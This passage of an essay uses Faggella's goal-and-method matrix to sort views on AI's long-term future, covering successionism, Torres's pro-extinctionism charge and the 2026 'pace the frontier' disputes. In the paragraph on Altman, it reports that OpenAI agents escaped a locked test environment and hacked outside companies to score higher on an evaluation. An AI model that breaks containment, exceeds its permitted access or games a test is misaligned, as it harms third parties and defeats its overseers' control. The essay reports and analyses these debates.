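Carson's objection puts him in column 2, and it is a better argument than its reception suggests. Much of Faggella's case rests on his suspicion that humanity will fade whatever we do. If people can keep AI as a tool, succession becomes one choice among several, and its supporters have to show that it is better than the others. Carson's position is harder to defend if the tools turn out to be conscious. Sutton's remark about slavery would then be a serious objection, and Carson would have to explain why such a mind should remain a tool or argue that nobody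 should build one.

Some guests agreed that humanity should not stay as it is, but they disagreed about what should follow. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told the reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, "off the leash". He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. His wish to leave AI uncontrolled suggests C3. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. His remark doesn't indicate his row, since someone who accepts human extinction could still want a slow and tightly controlled route to it.

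### Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks "successionism" is too gentle a word. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), written partly in response to the Vox article, Torres calls the view one form of "pro-extinctionism". Advocates of the other main form, in Torres's account, want people to turn themselves into posthumans who then replace the rest of us. Torres worries that readers who hear only about successionists will overlook this second group, which includes many who strongly object to AI successors.

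Some people in both camps say they would like ordinary humans to live on beside posthumans. Torres finds this totally implausible, because once greater minds ran the world, humans would be of no use to them and would still consume resources those minds could use for what they saw as better purposes.

Faggella more or less accepts that prediction. He told Koetsier that everything before us has faded and that he suspects we must too. In his partial defence, he says in interviews that he hopes for a "delightful bowing out", which is very different from a massacre, and he opposes the race that would make a massacre more likely. He also says he would love to be part of what comes next, so he isn't hostile to people. But he recommends a goal he expects to end with humanity's disappearance, and he thinks reaching it would be the great moral good. Torres's description fits him in that sense, even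 though he sees our disappearance as a loss that comes with the future he wants, not as its purpose.

Bostrom's proposal is the better answer to Torres, if it can work. Torres assumes that posthumans would consider any resources spent on humans a waste. That might be true of minds that care only about efficiency, but a mind that valued people for their own sake could spare a tiny fraction of what it had. Whether anyone can build such a mind and ensure that its successors keep its values is a technical question as well as a moral one. Faggella's two traits, consciousness and endless creativity, would not guarantee that a mind would value people, because it might have both and still have no interest in us.

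## How well does the matrix describe real disagreements?

The matrix is most useful for showing that allies can want different futures. It is less useful for describing most of the public debate about AI, which is about how dangerous the technology is, how soon it will arrive and whom to trust with it.

### Same hopes, different forecasts

Suppose Maya and Tom both belong in column 2 because they want strong AI to serve people as a tool. They are deciding whether to support a ten-year delay to AGI. Maya puts the chance that a rushed AGI ends in catastrophe at 20%, and Tom puts it at 1%. Both think the delay would halve the risk, and that ten more years without AGI's benefits, such as new medicines, would be as bad as adding two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Maya supports the delay because by her estimate it would cut the risk by ten points, but Tom doesn't, because by his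 it would cut the risk by only half a point.

Maya ends up in row A or B and Tom in row C, although they share every value. The matrix shows that they differ on method, but not that better evidence about a single number could lead them to agree. Real disagreements about that number are larger than theirs. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a comment by Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, who describes experts as split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

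Much of the gap comes from different views of alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what its developers intend. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will start near Tom's figure. Timing also matters, since a person who shares Maya's fears but expects AGI in 2070 might consider a halt today wasteful, because nobody could spend those ten years studying the systems that matter.

Faggella tends to ask people about the beliefs behind their placement, which would reveal these numbers in conversation. But anyone who sees only the finished chart will probably mistake a difference in forecasts for a difference in values.

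### Are the axes independent?

Faggella's definitions allow any goal to be combined with any method, but in practice the two are linked because people choose methods to serve their goals. Faggella observes that preservationists tend towards control. People who hope for posthuman minds need only one attempt to succeed, so they can accept looser rules unless they care which mind comes first.

The link between the two axes is far from perfect. Among eight figures whose views suggest a single cell, Bengio, Hendrycks, Goertzel and Sutton lie on the diagonal from A1 to C3, while Miotti, Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Faggella himself lie off it. Four exceptions are enough to justify a second axis, but the sample is weak evidence about people in general, because most of the placements are inferences and none of the eight is in column 1, where the link should be strongest.

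### Plans that depend on evidence

It is also hard to place someone in a single cell when their preferred speed depends on what happens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a leading proponent of acceleration, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

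Altman may have changed his mind and moved up the method axis, or he may have always favoured speed as long as nothing like this happened, in which case his view stayed the same. The matrix doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Faggella says that placements are not permanent, which allows for changes of mind but not for a plan that includes the change from the start.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described his shift towards stronger regulation as a response to evidence. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws requiring AI companies to be more transparent. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding rules modelled on those of agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration.

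Some campaigners explicitly make their support for a ban conditional. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement that had over 50,000 signatories. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that people can develop it "safely and controllably", and strong public support for doing so. This position is in row A until both conditions are met, after which it could be in almost any row. Someone in column 1 can sign hoping that the conditions are never met, and someone in column 3 can sign hoping that they soon will be. However, "controllably" suggests column 2, because a superintelligence that humans control is not yet a successor.

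### The disputes of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI company employees asked for the means to slow AI, Amodei proposed a law to do so, and critics of several kinds attacked his company. Here is how much of each position the matrix can capture, with every placement an inference:

| Position | Method axis | End-state axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July letter | Preparation for row B | Not stated |
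| Amodei's November proposals | Row B, close to A | Probably column 2 |
| David Sacks's objection to them | Against this plan, row uncertain | Not stated |
| November statement on Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |

In the July letter, which had 1,224 signatures within about a day, the signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An international effort belongs in row B, but the signers have not so far asked anyone to use the tools to slow development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Once the tools existed, the two might well disagree about using them.

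The letter's only description of the long run is "a dramatically better future". Mowshowitz considers this vagueness a strength because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Soares, however, objects to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it implies that AI is a great good that needs only a little extra care. He would have preferred a plain request for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

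The signers' comments show more about their positions than the letter does. Vie McCoy of OpenAI hopes for a galaxy in which many artificial superintelligences coexist, which suggests column 3. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wants to work with China "to ensure the future remains human", which suggests column 1 or 2. His comment is among the 70 that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. McCoy and Thiessen are a real counterpart to Karl and Ines, the invented campaigners who supported one treaty for opposite reasons. The matrix captures the apparent difference between their goals, which a list of signatures would miss.

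Faggella also backed the letter. He warned of two terrible extremes, "international tyranny and lock-in" and hurling uncontrollable AGI into the world, and said that people obviously needed something near the middle right now. The two extremes correspond closely to rows A and C, and the middle to row B. He commented only on the method, although he usually puts the question of ends first.

Amodei signed the letter and then went further. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and in November he proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps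 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Most of Amodei's plan fits row B, because Faggella models that row on today's order, which already includes aviation regulators. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block risky training, which pushes him towards row A. His column is less certain. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. These would all benefit humans, which suggests column 2, but someone in column 3 could want them all as a first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the question was not only whether to build AI but also how. That argument is about method and leaves open what should exist in a thousand years.

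According to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Someone could make this complaint because they want no AI rules, or because they want rules that Anthropic had no part in writing. We therefore can't place Sacks in row C or infer what future he wants from this remark alone.

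Karpf (2026) had already raised a similar suspicion about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he supports regulation. He thinks a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he also doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf and Sacks may belong at different heights on the method axis, yet both distrust the person proposing the rules. The axis measures how much control there is but not who exercises it, which is a serious omission because much of the argument in 2026 was about who should have that control.

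The third case hardly fits the matrix. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. A safety researcher might sign because Anthropic moves too fast, and an accelerationist because it lobbies for rules that would bind its rivals. These motives are guesses, but they show how people from opposite rows could sincerely sign the same statement.

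The complaint about dropped commitments also points to a gap in the method axis. Faggella's rows describe what governments do, so a company that slows down voluntarily has no row. Anthropic also slowed down somewhat, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Row C would allow a company either to make such a delay or to refuse one.

### Other maps

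The futurist FM-2030, born Fereydoon Esfandiary, proposed a new political axis in his 1973 manifesto *Up-Wingers*. He thought left and right both accept the basic limits of human life and only argue about how to live within them, whereas up-wingers accept no limit as permanent. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas describes how the transhumanists Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later adapted the idea. In their version, the up wing takes risks with new technology and the down wing is precautionary and environmentally minded. Thomas notes that "up" thereby changed from a vision of the future to a claim about how to get there.

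In the matrix's terms, the word's meaning shifted from the columns to the rows. Faggella would be firmly up in the first sense and only partly up in the second. The matrix's main advantage over this older axis is that it separates the two senses.

Thomas also argues that down-wingers should reject up and down as the poles of future politics, because technology cannot settle questions of power, justice and equality. The same objection applies to Faggella's grid. C3 could lead either to a world where a few billionaires own the posthuman minds or to Goertzel's network with no single owner, and most people would care a great deal which they got.

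In *A New Political Compass*, an essay for Noema magazine, Zimmer sorts people by what they think life is. The up wing sees it as information processing that should expand into the cosmos, while the down wing sees it as a complex system that people should keep in balance. His scale has seven steps, from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AGI built fast and without oversight, to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children.

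The matrix ignores ecology. An environmentalist who wants the human population to shrink and a supporter of voluntary human extinction could both belong in column 1, along with the people who most want humans to survive.

Zimmer's compass has the opposite weakness on method. It puts effective accelerationists and the Future of Life Institute on the same wing, one step apart, although the institute has campaigned for a pause and a prohibition. On the matrix they would be at opposite ends of the method axis. Zimmer also restricts his compass to people who have moved their loyalty from humanity to life as a whole, which leaves out most of columns 1 and 2, including Miotti.

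The AI researcher Hugo de Garis proposed a simpler division in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. Cosmists want to build godlike machines, Terrans want to stop them, and he expected the conflict to end in a war that would kill billions. Cosmists belong in column 3 of the matrix, and most people in the other columns would side with the Terrans. The matrix leaves out how far each side might go, which de Garis includes, so two people in A1 could disagree about whether their cause justifies violence. But de Garis's division has no good place for a patient successionist, who shares the Cosmists' goal and might vote with the Terrans for decades.

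Torres, who attacks successionism as a form of pro-extinctionism, has also sorted views about how bad human extinction would be into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as future happiness, art and science. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most people who hold them oppose killing anyone to bring that about. Nearly everyone in all three groups would condemn an AI that killed everyone, so their views on extinction don't show what rules they would want for AI, which the matrix records on one of its axes.

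Torres's categories separate objections that the matrix groups together. If everyone freely chose Faggella's "delightful bowing out" and nobody suffered, someone with an equivalence view would have no objection, but someone with a further-loss view would still want to know what the successor preserved. They might reject even a happy, conscious successor if it didn't value human music or friendship.
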